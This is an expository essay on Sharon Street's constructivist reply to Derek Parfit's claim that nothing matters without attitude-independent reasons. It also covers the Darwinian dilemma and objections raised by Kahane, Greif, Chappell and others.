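# Sharon Street's reply to Derek Parfit on whether anything matters without objective reasons

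## Parfit's claim that nothing matters without objective reasons

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher who spent his career at Oxford. In *On What Matters*, whose first two volumes came out in 2011, he argued that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them, and that if this were false, nothing would matter. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, replied in a chapter published in 2017. She argued that things can matter even if nothing matters independently of whether anyone cares about it, and that we have little ground for believing that anything does. Their dispute is part of metaethics, which asks what claims about value mean and what, if anything, could make them true. The easiest way to approach Parfit's view is through a story he took from R. M. Hare, an older Oxford philosopher.

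Hare, in *Nothing Matters* (1972), an essay that Hauskeller (2017) dates to 1957, describes an eighteen-year-old from Lausanne who came to stay. The boy had just left school, was sincerely religious, and struck the Hares as cheerful. They put their few French books by his bed, including Camus's *L'Étranger*. After about a week, he had concluded that nothing matters. He asked for cigarettes, though he had not smoked before, shut himself in his room with them, and said nothing at meals.

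Hare treated this as a mistake about a word. He got the boy to agree that when we say something matters, we express concern about it. Concern is always somebody's, so whenever anyone says that something matters or doesn't, we can ask whose concern they mean. The boy was plainly concerned about several things, as every real person is, so he could only have been pretending when he said "nothing matters". He had imagined mattering as a sort of activity, looked for things engaged in it, and found none.

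In *Normativity* (2006), Parfit thought that the cure rested on a misunderstanding by Hare. Hare was a non-cognitivist, who held that value statements express attitudes, or something like commands, and do not describe anything. He never gave the boy the obvious reply that suffering, for one, does matter, because on his view there was no such fact. But the boy had presumably noticed that people care about things. He doubted whether anything is worth caring about, and learning that he himself cared about some things does not settle that doubt.

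In his defence, Hare said he did not understand what anyone meant by the objectivity of values. He imagined one world whose fabric contains values and another that has lost them, with the people in both still caring about exactly the same things, and he could see no difference between the two. Parfit replied by imagining an empiricist about arithmetic, who thinks that 5 + 3 = 8 is true because people who add 3 to 5 nearly always get 8. This person says that calling the sum a necessary truth adds nothing, because mathematicians would reach all the same answers in a world just like ours but without the necessity. We can conceive of no difference between those two worlds, but only because one of them is itself inconceivable. Likewise, if it is true that intense suffering is bad, it is true in every possible world, and if the idea makes no sense, suffering is bad in none. Either way, we cannot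 compare Hare's two worlds, so failing to find a difference between them is no evidence about whether objective value makes sense.

This reply seems right but limited, as Parfit acknowledged when he left open which of the two worlds is impossible. In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane (2016) draws out the uncomfortable possibility that Parfit is right about what the boy meant while Hare is right that nothing matters objectively. If to matter is to matter objectively, and nothing matters objectively, then nothing matters. This conclusion is nihilism, the view that nothing matters and no one has any reason to do anything. J. L. Mackie, who thought ordinary moral talk rests on a false belief in objective values, had pointed out the possibility decades earlier. Parfit accepts that to matter is to matter objectively, so to avoid nihilism he has to hold that some things do matter objectively.

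### What Parfit means by a reason

Parfit uses "reason" to mean a fact that counts in favour of doing, wanting or believing something, which philosophers call a normative reason. For example, the fact that calling an ambulance would save a life is a reason to call one, and someone's fingerprints on a gun are a reason to believe that they held it. In everyday speech "reason" can also mean a cause, as in "the reason he shouted was that he had slept badly", but Parfit does not use the word in that sense here.

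In the opening pages of *On What Matters*, Parfit admits that the concept of a reason is hard to explain. Saying that a reason "counts in favour of" something is circular, because the phrase means roughly "gives a reason for". He thinks people come to grasp the concept, like those of time, consciousness and possibility, by thinking thoughts that use it. One such thought, he suggests, is that agony is something each of us has reason, at any time, to want not to undergo. Michael Smith quotes these pages at length in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*.

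Smith doubts that the concept of a reason is basic. He suggests that a reason to believe something is roughly evidence that it is true, and philosophers have theories of evidence. Hume's theory, on which a fact supports a belief only by entailing it, is too strict, but it shows what an analysis might look like. If we can analyse reasons for belief, we should be able to analyse reasons for desire too, unless the concept of a reason groups unrelated things together, like the concept of being either a number or a dog. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, Smith says that a reason to want something is a consideration that supports the claim that the thing is desirable. But "desirable" here means deserving of desire, and a defender of Parfit will ask how to explain that without appealing to reasons again. Smith does at least show that Parfit did little to prove his claim that the concept is indefinable.

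Parfit also claims that what agony is like gives each of us a reason to want to avoid it, whatever we now want or value and whatever we would value after reflection. A truth of this sort is attitude-independent (many writers call it "stance-independent"). Street uses "realism" for the view that some truths about reasons are attitude-independent, and "antirealism" for the view that there are truths about reasons but all of them depend on the attitudes of creatures who value things. An antirealist in this sense is not a nihilist, or at least does not intend to be one.

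Parfit thinks the intention fails. In his *Responses* (2017) to another set of critics, he separates two senses of "matters". A thing matters in the psychological sense if someone cares about it, and in the normative, or reason-implying, sense if we have reasons to care about it, whether or not we do. Nihilists must mean the normative sense, because people obviously care about things. Parfit thinks that if all reasons come from the agent's present desires, the nature of agony gives nobody a reason to want to avoid it. It is then hard to see what else could give anyone a reason to care about anything. If even agony doesn't matter, he writes, nothing does. People would still care about things, but they would have no reason to. Street rejects the inference that without attitude-independent reasons there are no reasons at all.

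Parfit required these truths to be irreducibly normative as well as attitude-independent, meaning that the same facts could not be stated in the vocabulary of psychology or physics. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) called both non-cognitivism and naturalism "close to Nihilism". Naturalism holds that facts about reasons are facts of the kind the sciences could study. A claim can be irreducibly normative and still make our reasons depend on our attitudes. Someone might hold, as an irreducibly normative truth, that we have reason to do only what we would want to do after careful deliberation. Parfit grants that this is a real claim about reasons, but he objects that, on this view, what agony is like still gives us no reason to want to avoid it.

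Parfit said that if truths about what matters were reducible, or were only expressions of attitude, then he, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross "would have wasted much of our lives". (Sidgwick and Ross were earlier British moralists who also believed in irreducible truths.) In *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Mark Schroeder offers a proof that Parfit need not have worried. Its premises are that progress in substantive ethics is one of the things that matter most, that Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* is among the century's most important contributions to it, and that nobody who has made such a contribution has wasted his life.

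None of those premises is about metaethics. Schroeder believes that what it is for something to matter can be explained in non-normative terms, but he is more certain that things matter than he is of any such account, and he would have to give up the account if the two conflicted. So if his whole view is true, the proof succeeds. Parfit thinks the two do conflict, so the proof could not have comforted him. Still, Schroeder reasonably says that Parfit's large personal stake should make us wary of his intuitions here. The remark about wasted lives is not extra evidence for Parfit's view, because it assumes that reducible mattering would not be enough. Kahane also points out that the fear of nihilism is odd, because if nothing mattered, it could not matter that nothing did, and there would be no reason to despair.

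### Truths without strange entities

Anyone who believes in irreducible, attitude-independent truths about reasons has to say what these are truths about. One answer is that reality has an extra layer of counting-in-favour relations, which no instrument could detect and which cause nothing. Parfit calls this metaphysical non-naturalism and rejects it. As Jussi Suikkanen reports in *Non-Realist Cognitivism, Truth, and Objectivity* (2017), Parfit found such a layer too queer to fit a scientific view of the world, and it also raises the puzzle of how we could know about it. Yet critics took him to believe in such a layer. Julia Driver complained that he had dispensed with supernatural agents only to rely on "another hidden, occult realm".

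Parfit's answer is a view he sketched in 2011 and renamed non-realist cognitivism in Volume Three. It is cognitivist because it holds that to judge that we have a reason to avoid agony is to have a belief, and that some beliefs of this kind are true. It is non-realist because it denies that every true claim is true by correctly describing some part of reality. Parfit thinks that claims about rivers and planets are true in this way, but that some other claims are not. His view allows that two plus two equals four, that no statement is both wholly true and wholly false, and that some things that never happened could have happened, without anything having to exist, even in a Platonic heaven, to make these claims true. Arithmetic therefore does not depend on the existence of numbers. He proposes that truths about reasons have the same standing. We do not find them by observation, the basic ones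 could not have been otherwise, and accepting them does not commit us to the existence of strange objects.

Parfit holds that agony can have the property of being bad without that property being a strange object, because the word "property" has a very thin use. Saying that a proof has the property of being valid adds nothing to saying that it is valid. He calls properties in this sense pleonastic, or description-fitting, and to be one, a property only has to fit the words we use to refer to it. For example, being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4 both necessarily belong to the number 2 and to nothing else, so by one common standard they are the same property. In the description-fitting sense they are two properties, because what it is to be the only even prime differs from what it is to be the positive square root of 4. Similarly, being wrong can differ from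 every natural property, even one that all and only wrong acts share, without being an additional part of the world.

Parfit also says, in the same thin sense of "property", that the Sun has the property of being hot. This adds nothing to "the Sun is hot", yet heat is clearly a real part of the world. So Parfit can't show that badness is metaphysically harmless by pointing out that the rewording is harmless. He needs the comparison with arithmetic to show that.

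The status of mathematical truth is as disputed as that of truths about value. Some philosophers think that arithmetic describes abstract objects that really exist, and others think it is a useful fiction and strictly speaking false. Parfit's comparison presupposes that both camps are wrong. Suikkanen notes that this creates a tension, because claims about numbers and possibilities, taken at face value, posit peculiar entities. Someone who reads them that way cannot use them as the model for reasons and also reject metaphysical non-naturalism for its peculiar entities.

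Suikkanen then asks what it is for a claim about reasons to be true if no part of reality makes it true. Parfit explicitly denies that such claims are true by corresponding to the facts. Theories on which truth is coherence among beliefs, or what is useful to believe, would lead to a relativism about reasons that he could not accept. He might tie truth to what we could justify, or treat it as another concept that nobody can explain, but neither option is clearly satisfactory.

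Parfit addresses some of this in his reply to Driver, who had said that if we cannot explain why agony is bad, the claim that it is bad looks arbitrary. Parfit answers that explanations run out in every such subject. We may be unable to say why two plus two must equal four, but this gives us no serious ground for doubting that it does. That seems a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it helps less with someone who doubts that there are any truths about reasons. Parfit had conceded in *Normativity* that the analogy is only partial, because no one denies that there are mathematical truths, while many people deny that there are normative ones.

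### The two books of 2017

In 2010 Peter Singer taught a seminar on a draft of *On What Matters*, and he then collected responses to it in *Does Anything Really Matter?* Andrew Sepielli notes in a review of the collection that Parfit had criticised most of the contributors' views at length. Singer planned to include Parfit's replies in the same book, but they grew too long for it and became most of *On What Matters*, Volume Three. Oxford University Press published both books in 2017, after Parfit's death on 1 January that year.

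By then he had changed how he dealt with opponents. In Volume Two he often argued that they lacked the concept of a normative reason or did not really believe their own theories. Larry Temkin, one of Singer's contributors, urged him to look for what the rival views got right. In *On What Matters*, Volume Three, Parfit (2017) says that he has resolved his main disagreements with two of these opponents, the naturalist Peter Railton and the expressivist Allan Gibbard. Gibbard's expressivism develops the kind of view Hare held.

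Parfit's smaller settlement with the naturalist David Copp illustrates how these agreements work. Suppose that acts are wrong if and only if they undermine the general welfare. Copp says that "this act will undermine the general welfare" and "this act will be wrong" then state the same fact in the world. But he also uses "fact" in a second sense, to mean a true proposition, and in that sense the two sentences state different facts, one of which is not natural. Parfit replies that this is all he wanted, since he never meant his normative truths to be extra items in the world.

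The larger agreements follow a similar pattern. Gibbard grants that there are irreducibly normative truths, and Parfit grants that an expressivist can explain much of our thinking about reasons. Railton does not object to description-fitting properties so long as nobody treats them as additions to what exists. It is doubtful that these agreements go deep. In his reply in Volume Three, Gibbard suggests that what Parfit calls a property in the description-fitting sense is what Gibbard would call the concept of a property. If that is right, the two have agreed about our concepts and set aside the question about the world on which they used to disagree.

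Parfit kept attitude-independence throughout. He changed his view of what makes truths about reasons true, and came to hold that no part of reality has to make them true. On his view, someone who does not care at all about agony next week still has a reason to care, and would have it even if nobody cared. The labels are confusing because Parfit uses "non-realist" for the view that truths about reasons do not describe a part of reality, while Street uses "realist" for the view that some of these truths hold whatever anyone values. By her definition, Parfit is a realist even in Volume Three, where he defends non-realist cognitivism. He offered her no settlement like the one he reached with Gibbard.

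## Street's answer that things matter because creatures value them

Street's main complaint in "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", her chapter in Singer's collection, is that Parfit treats two views as one. She accepts the first, that "there are normative truths and we have some idea of what they are", but challenges the second, which adds that these truths are "robustly attitude-independent". According to Fritz McDonald's (2018) review of the collection, Street holds that we can all grasp the basic notion of a normative reason without believing in robust ones.

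Street uses "really" in her title to refer to the robust view, on which things matter independently of what creatures value. She denies that anything matters in that sense. Agony, friendship and the welfare of one's children can still matter, because creatures care about them. The rest of the title plays on the name of Parfit's book, *On What Matters*. Street thinks that people who reject robust mattering give up a philosophical theory about the things they care about, and that those things matter as before.

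Parfit's inference from "no attitude-independent reasons" to "no reasons" is invalid without the further premise that if there are any reasons, some are attitude-independent. The same form of inference would show that nobody owns land, since nobody owns it independently of all laws and customs. Parfit might defend the premise as a truth about meaning, so that "a reason that depends on what I value" would be a contradiction, like "a married bachelor". Or he might rely on his argument that if even agony doesn't matter, nothing does.

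Street can reply that, on her view, almost everyone has a strong reason to avoid agony because almost everyone hates being in it. She can't say the same of an imagined person who would be wholly indifferent to future agony even after full reflection. That may be an unwelcome result, but even if this person has no reason to avoid agony, it doesn't follow that the rest of us have none.

### How a person can be wrong about their own reasons

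Street uses Humean constructivism to explain how valuing could make anything true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivists think that some idealised process of deliberation, choice or agreement determines what we ought to do. In Street's version, the process starts from each person's own values.

Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains how Street's view works. To value something is to judge that some fact is a reason for some response, and Street calls everything a person values that person's standpoint. A fact is a reason for someone if the judgement that it is one follows from their other judgements together with the non-normative facts, including any they don't know. People have these reasons whether or not they work them out. The view is Humean because nothing guarantees that different people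 will end up with the same reasons. Kantian constructivists, by contrast, hope to show that the same moral conclusions follow from every standpoint.

The word "follows" raises a difficulty. If a rule that we should take the means to our ends binds us whatever we value, it is an attitude-independent truth about reasons, and accepting it would make Street a realist. She responds by treating the rule as part of what valuing is. Greif illustrates this with Joe, who judges that he absolutely must be home before midnight, knows that only the last train will get him there, and judges that he has no reason at all to catch it. On Street's account, Joe doesn't actually judge that he must get home, just as someone without children isn't a parent, so he hasn't broken a norm.

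On this view, people can easily be wrong about their reasons. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Street describes Alex, who is weighing the pleasures of smoking against his future health. Suppose he concludes that he should keep smoking. He also thinks he has strong reasons to accomplish certain projects in his seventies, which will require good health. If smoking is likely to have ruined his health by then, his own values and the facts together imply that he has most reason to stop. His conclusion is then wrong, however certain he feels, and a doctor who knew his plans might know his reasons better than he does.

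Parfit would agree that Alex has a reason to stop, but on different grounds. Kantymir (2016) explains in *Varieties of Objectivity* that Parfit thinks the fact that smoking shortens life gives everyone a reason not to smoke, including people who don't care about living long. Another smoker, Ben, has no plans for old age and would have none however long and clearly he thought about it. On Parfit's view Ben still has a reason to stop, while on Street's he has one only if something else he values gives him one.

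### The dispute over Williams

Bernard Williams, the British philosopher whose disagreement troubled Parfit most persistently, would have sided with Street about Ben. Williams held that all reasons are internal, meaning that a person could reach them by sound deliberation from motives they already have. He compared claims about someone's reasons to advice that begins "If I were you...", where the adviser tries to start from the other person's concerns. An external reason would be one that Ben had even though he could not reach it by sound deliberation from his existing motives.

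Parfit suspected that by a sentence like "Ben has a reason to stop", Williams meant only that Ben would be moved to stop if he deliberated well, and so was not talking about normative reasons. Internalism would then be true by definition, and would not be a claim about which facts count in favour of anything. In Volume Three, Parfit even said that Williams had nothing to say about external reasons, and so could not have disagreed with him about them.

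Sepielli reports that Street thinks we should treat internalism as a substantive thesis about which reasons there are. Someone can claim that only pleasure is good without defining the word "good". Similarly, Williams can use "reason" in Parfit's sense and claim that facts are reasons only when they connect with the agent's motives. McDonald adds that Street accuses Parfit of treating "are there any reasons?" and "are there any external reasons?" as the same question, though Williams answered yes to the first and no to the second.

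Street seems right about this. A review of Volume Three in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* makes a similar point, that Williams coined the two terms to talk about all reasons and to claim that all of them are internal. Williams also argued for this claim, which would have been pointless if he had meant it as a definition. None of this shows that internalism is true, and Parfit could still say that Ben is a counterexample. But Parfit would then be disagreeing with Williams about Ben's reasons, which he said could not happen.

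### Whether Street's reasons are normative

Parfit gave Street's constructivism its own chapter in Volume Three, in a part titled "Normative and Psychological Reasons". The title fits his usual objection that views basing reasons on attitudes leave us only with the psychological sense of "matters".

Parfit makes this sort of charge against a related view in his reply to Julia Driver. Driver defends what she calls Substantive Humean Constructivism, on which certain reasons apply to all social beings because of what evaluating things involves. She says that on views like hers, things matter as much as anything can be said to matter. Parfit answers that this implies nothing can be said to matter in the "purely normative reason-implying sense". He later grants that *On What Matters* had not discussed substantive forms of Humean constructivism, "partly because I know too little about them". So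 in his answer to Driver he assumes that constructivist reasons aren't normative reasons, and he doesn't argue for this from the details of her view.

For something to matter in Parfit's sense, we need only have reasons to care about it, whether or not we do. His claim that nothing matters without objective reasons is therefore harder to use against Street. Suppose Alex hardly ever thinks about his lungs. On Street's account, he still has reason to care about them because his plans depend on them. If Street and Parfit mean the same thing by "reason", Alex's lungs matter in Parfit's sense.

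Parfit could still question whether Street's account captures what it means for something to be a reason. Street holds that a fact's being a reason for Alex consists in a certain judgement surviving scrutiny from his other judgements. Parfit may say that this is a fact about Alex's psychology and about what follows from what, and that calling it a reason doesn't make it normative. If Street says instead that such facts give Alex a reason, she makes a normative claim that seems to hold whatever anybody values, which by her own definition would make her a realist. She can appeal to her account of valuing, on which nobody can value an end while denying that there is any reason to take the means. That explains why Alex must think he has a reason once he sees the connection, but it doesn't clearly explain why he has one. This seems to be the weakest point in her theory.

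Parfit ends his reply to Driver by appealing to Hume. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". But he also wrote that our tendency to prefer small goods in the near future to larger, later ones "causes more fatal errors in our conduct" than any other quality in human nature. Parfit concludes that Hume really believed we have reasons to want what is better for us. Street could accept the remark about errors without changing her theory. People who prefer what they acknowledge to be the lesser good are going wrong by their own standards, and her theory allows for that sort of mistake.

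Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do would not settle what to do. If so, someone could learn that agony matters in Parfit's sense and still not have settled whether to care about it. Parfit would presumably reply that asking whether to care about agony is the same as asking whether there is reason to, so nothing is left to settle. But Street can say the same about her reasons, so this reply gives him no advantage over her.

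### Kahane's argument from the meaning of "matters"

Kahane's argument for nihilism has two premises, that nothing matters objectively and that to matter is to matter objectively. Street accepts the first, so she has to reject the second. The obvious answer is that some things clearly do matter, so this account of mattering must be mistaken.

Kahane doubts that this is enough. Whether "matters" means "matters objectively" is a question about our language, and our use of the word might give strong evidence that it does. The claim that some things matter isn't about language, so it is unclear how it could outweigh that evidence. The answer also relies on a confidence that some people lack, including Hare's Swiss guest after he read Camus and some philosophers who side with Mackie. Kahane thinks only that we can't rule out nihilism in this way, not that it is true.

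Kahane's argument works if objectivity is part of what "matters" means, as magic powers are part of what "witch" means. When people stopped believing in magic, they stopped saying that there were witches. Street's view avoids the argument if objectivity is only an assumption about what matters, which people could drop and still use the word. Physicists did this with "simultaneous". Before Einstein, people assumed that whether two distant events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who is measuring. When physicists learned that it depends on how the observer is moving, they dropped the assumption and kept the word.

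Parfit gives Street some support by granting that people who base all reasons on what we would want after deliberation are making a real claim about reasons. If they aren't misusing the word, attitude-independence isn't part of what "reason" means. Parfit explains the normative sense of "matters" in terms of reasons, so it is hard to see how attitude-independence could be part of what "matters" means either. He would then have to defend his missing premise as a truth about reasons, and his case for it would rest on examples such as agony.

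### Greif's objections

Greif argues that Street's theory achieves less than she hopes, even if its reasons are normative ones. His most serious objection concerns conflicts between values. Suppose a man values both smoking and his long-term health. If we start from his health, he should give up smoking, but if we start from his enjoyment of smoking, he should stop worrying about his health. Street says we should start from whatever he values most strongly, because that is most truly his own. Greif asks whether this rule is part of what valuing is, like the rule Joe broke. It doesn't seem to be, because a man who gave priority to his weaker value might be irrational but would still be valuing things. So the rule looks like an independent norm of rationality, which Street was trying to do without.

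Street might reply that how strongly he values each thing is already part of his standpoint, so he needs no extra norm to rank them. This reply helps less with Greif's other case, a closeted lesbian whose sexuality is a single strong value that conflicts with several weaker ones, including her religion and her fear of rejection. We can't tell from the idea of valuing whether the weaker values together outweigh the strong one. Street could accept that in some such cases there is no fact about what a person has most reason to do. Parfit could hardly object in principle, since he thinks truths about relative value are often indeterminate or imprecise. But conflicts like this are common, and if Street's theory gave no answer in most of them, it would leave people with far fewer reasons than they suppose.

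Greif also doubts that there is as much room for error as Street claims. Suppose Alex comes to see that smoking will wreck his plans, says "To hell with it!" and carries on. Either he is still wrong about his reasons, or he has stopped valuing the plans so much and is making no mistake. Greif thinks Street has no way to tell which. But we often can tell. If Alex goes on saving for his projects and curses himself after every cigarette, he probably still values them. Even where nobody can tell, there may be a difference. Street's rule about means and ends does limit the errors she can recognise, though. Someone who sees that an end requires a certain step, and sincerely denies having any reason to take it, doesn't count as judging that the end must be achieved. The clearest errors are those of people who have missed a fact or failed to see what their own values together imply. These include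 many human mistakes, but they exclude the case of someone whose values are coherent but whom we still want to call mistaken.

In a related objection about the past, Greif imagines a former Ku Klux Klan member who deeply regrets having joined. When he joined, he knew all the relevant facts, and nothing else he valued counted against joining. On Street's theory, he had no decisive reason at the time not to join. Greif concludes that the man can't be right to regret it. That doesn't follow, because what he has reason to regret now depends on what he values now, and he now cares about the people he terrorised. However, he probably also wants to say that he ought not to have joined, and that he had every reason not to. If the case is as Greif describes it, Street has to deny this.

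Greif's complaint that mistakes can create reasons is weaker. If I give up one of my values because I reasoned badly, my standpoint changes, and so do my reasons. Greif thinks this makes it hard to take our reasons seriously. But on any view, past mistakes affect what we have reason to do now, just as someone who foolishly promises to run a marathon has a reason to start training.

He also says that the theory is just individual relativism under a new name. Street does avoid one kind of relativism. On her view, Alex's own standards decide whether he has a reason to stop smoking, whoever is speaking, so two other people can disagree about his reasons and one of them can be right. But whether it is wrong to torture children for fun has no answer on her view until we say whose standpoint we mean. Kantymir similarly objects that personal values can't account for the authority of moral claims.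 Street also applies the theory to reasons for belief, and Greif points out that whether someone ought to accept constructivism would then depend on that person's standards for good theories. Anyone who wants to persuade Parfit has to appeal to standards he accepts, whichever theory is true, so this consequence is less odd than it sounds.

### Temkin's values of intermediate strength

In Volume Two, Parfit wrote that normativity "is either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts". Larry Temkin, in his chapter of Singer's collection, thinks there are more options. Sepielli quotes him as saying that between very robust values and pale ones that are little better than nihilism, "many other types of values are possible", with differing degrees of strength. Temkin surveys views on which values depend on minds, or hold for some people and not for others, or might have been different.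 For example, if human nature led every human being to value the company of others, the value of company would depend on minds and might have been different, but it would still be much more robust than a preference for one flavour of ice cream over another.

Temkin's suggestion helps Street because it allows constructivist values to fall short of what Parfit wanted without amounting to nothing. But the meaning of "strength" and "robustness" is not obvious. Sepielli notes that they don't correspond to the usual distinctions in metaethics, such as whether values are reducible or depend on minds. He suspects that the terms stand for whatever people hope to get from objective values, such as assurance that a person's worth doesn't depend on rank or power, or that the universe isn't simply indifferent. He thinks this may be close to what Parfit had in mind when he asked so urgently whether anything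 really matters.

If so, a reader could accept Street's distinction, agree that things matter on her view, and still think it would be a real loss if nothing mattered in the robust sense. A prisoner whose torturer has thought everything through and cares nothing for other people's pain would want the torturer to have a reason to stop. Street can say that the prisoner's pain matters to the prisoner and to everyone whose values include concern for others, but she can't promise that it gives the torturer any reason to stop.

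## Whether evolution undermines belief in objective reasons

The prisoner may want the torturer to have an attitude-independent reason to stop, but that is no ground for believing that there are such reasons. Street thinks we have little ground at all. Her main argument, the Darwinian dilemma, is older than her reply to Parfit. In outline, Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues as follows:

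1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. If there are attitude-independent truths about reasons, this influence either had nothing to do with them or was connected with them in some way.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, only an extraordinary coincidence would make our values match them, so most of our beliefs about reasons are probably false.
4. If there was a connection, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise these truths.
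5. That is a poor explanation of our values, because a simpler and more informative one doesn't mention such truths.
6. So realists must accept either that they are probably wrong about most of what matters or a poor piece of science.

The evolutionary argument doesn't strictly show that realism is false, since there might be attitude-independent truths that nobody knows. Street finds it far-fetched that we are mostly wrong about what matters, so she rejects realism. Parfit can't defend realism by appealing to unknown truths, because he claims to know that we have reason to avoid agony.

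Street admits the first step is partly speculative. But nearly everyone thinks they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has helped them deserves help in return. Creatures who valued the opposite would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks animals inherit unreflective tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, as a bird feels a pull to feed its chicks, rather than beliefs like "one ought to return favours". She thinks our considered judgements grew out of tendencies like these. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't their own, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. If we had evolved like lions, we would presumably have different considered views about infanticide.

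Suppose a realist says that natural selection shaped our values but had no connection with the truth about reasons. Street compares forming values this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might land there, but nobody should expect it to. The realist may answer that we can steer by thinking critically about our values, as people have done for thousands of years. Street agrees that this has changed our values a great deal. But we can only criticise some values by relying on others. If selection pushed them all in directions unrelated to the truth, checking some against the rest won't bring us any nearer to the truth.

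The realist's other option is to say that selection favoured people who could tell what they had reason to do. Parfit himself had suggested that humans evolved an ability to respond to reasons, much as cheetahs evolved their speed. Street calls this the tracking account. She proposes instead the adaptive link account, which says that our ancestors' values helped them because of what those values made them do. A Venus flytrap gets fed because it snaps shut when an insect lands, and people who feel that one favour calls for another tend to get more help. Whether they really have a reason to return the favour makes no difference to how many children they leave.

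The adaptive link account is simpler than the tracking account, which doesn't make clear how knowing truths about reasons would have helped anyone. Noticing predators helped our ancestors avoid being eaten. Detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves wouldn't have helped them, and the equipment for it would have used energy. Truths about reasons seem even less worth detecting if, as Parfit thinks, they have no effects. The tracking account also explains less. People have a deep tendency to favour their own group over outsiders, who are less likely to be relatives or to return a favour. A realist who thinks this favouritism is wrong can't say that we evolved it because it was right. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to tracking all fail. But even if some realists can defend the tracking account, those who think truths about reasons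 have no effects will find it much harder.

An antirealist can accept all the biology and hold that our reasons depend on the values that selection, culture and much else gave us. Selection led us to think that breaking a bone is bad, and on Street's view it is no coincidence that we are right, since breaking a bone is bad partly because we mind it. There was no truth about the badness of broken bones, prior to our values, that our ancestors might have missed.

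Agony might still seem to be an exception, because it seems bad whatever our evolutionary history. Street considers two accounts of pain in reply. On the first, pain is just a kind of sensation, which someone could have without minding it. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. He should let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to end it. On the second, a sensation is pain only if the person who has it feels inclined to stop it, so its badness depends on that person's attitude.

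Parfit could accept the second description of pain and still disagree with Street. He thinks next week's agony gives me a reason to avoid it even if I don't now care about next week. Even if my dislike of the sensation when it comes is part of what makes it agony, my reason to avoid it may not depend on what I care about now. Street can apply the evolutionary argument to this belief as well, since selection would favour people who cared about their own futures.

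### Using our values to check our values

Parfit had already answered Street in Volume Two. He thought evolution could have made us reliable about some reasons, because some of what it led us to believe is true. Street wanted him to show this without assuming that any of our normative beliefs are true, and he replied that nobody could. In *Knowing What Matters*, his chapter for Singer's collection, Chappell (2012) quotes Parfit's comparison of this demand to a whimsical despot's order to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time. We couldn't do this, but the clock might still be right.

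In her 2017 chapter, as Sepielli reports, Street calls this kind of explanation "unacceptable" because Parfit uses the judgements in question to vindicate the process that produced them. If I suspect that my fuel gauge is broken, I can't check it by writing down its reading and then comparing the gauge with my notes, since any gauge would pass that test. Any set of values would pass it too. Creatures who had evolved to think suffering good could say that evolution had fortunately led them to see how good it is. Street's complaint is that realists have no reason to think their clock is right, though Parfit is correct that failing to meet the despot's demand wouldn't show that it was wrong.

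Chappell thinks Parfit should have stood by his reply. Instead, Parfit conceded that if evolution had produced most of our normative beliefs, this would cast strong doubt on our ability to recognise which ones are credible. He then spent several pages arguing that it hadn't. Chappell finds this puzzling, because if evolution didn't produce those beliefs, some other natural cause did, and that cause is also distinct from the normative truths. Street agrees that the problem is wider than evolution, and ends her 2006 paper by saying that any good scientific explanation of our values is a problem for realists.

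Chappell prefers to judge beliefs by their content rather than their causes. To find out whether an alien species was morally reliable, we would do best to look at what it valued. We could be fairly confident in a species whose members were kind to each other, but not in one whose members enjoyed gratuitous torture. We can judge ourselves in the same way. Chappell admits that this is circular and won't persuade a sceptic. He wants to show only that realists can consistently keep their beliefs after hearing Street's argument.

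### The normative lottery

In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It* (2016), Street compares such realists to someone who insists that she has won the New York Lottery, with no reason to think so except that she entered it. Dogramaci states the general idea in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (2021). If *n* people all disagree with each other, and none of them has any special basis for thinking they are better placed than the rest, each has at best a 1-in-*n* chance of being right.

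For example, suppose there are 1,000 coherent sets of values, exactly one of which is correct, and that evolution could have given us any of them. If each is equally likely to be correct, the chance that ours is correct is 0.1 per cent. People with any of the other 999 sets would feel as confident as we do, so our confidence doesn't make ours more likely to be correct.

Chappell replies that nothing requires us to give each set the same odds. We should do so with lottery tickets because we know that a chance process picks the winner, but no chance process settled whether pain is bad. Suppose we begin by giving a 60 per cent probability to our own set, on which pain is bad, and share the other 40 per cent among the remaining 999. Street then tells us that evolution would have given us these values whichever set was correct. By the ordinary rules of probability, evidence that is equally likely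 on every hypothesis shouldn't change our probability for any of them. So we should still give our own set 60 per cent.

This shows that the evolutionary story can't by itself lower our confidence to 0.1 per cent. But creatures who loved pain could start with 60 per cent on their own set and reason in the same way. Chappell accepts this, and says that their view has the same structure as ours but is wrong on the substance. If our 60 per cent came from how obvious it seems to us that pain is bad, Street can say that this would have seemed just as obvious if it were false. So Chappell has to hold, and does hold, that it was reasonable to think pain probably bad before taking any account of how things seem to creatures like us. Street has not shown that this position is incoherent, but it is hard to see how anyone could defend it to a person who didn't already agree.

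Parfit adds that if Street says we really ought to assign equal odds, whatever our own standards of reasoning, she is asserting an attitude-independent truth. On his view, her argument against realism would then depend on realism, so it couldn't be sound. This objection seems too quick, because Street can assume realism for the sake of argument and show that it leads to a conclusion realists can't accept.

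### Two ways to explain reliability

Chappell traces the dispute to a difference between two kinds of explanation. A substantive explanation of why we are reliable about some subject assumes particular claims about that subject and shows how we would come to believe them. Realists give one when they say that kindness is good and that social animals tend to evolve to think so. A constitutive explanation relies only on the general nature of the subject. Physical objects by their nature affect other things, including our eyes, so we can explain in general terms how we detect them. Street can also give a constitutive explanation of how we know our reasons. If our reasons are whatever follows from our own values and the facts, we can expect to find them by reasoning from those values. Chappell thinks Street accepts only constitutive explanations, and he advises realists to reject this restriction.

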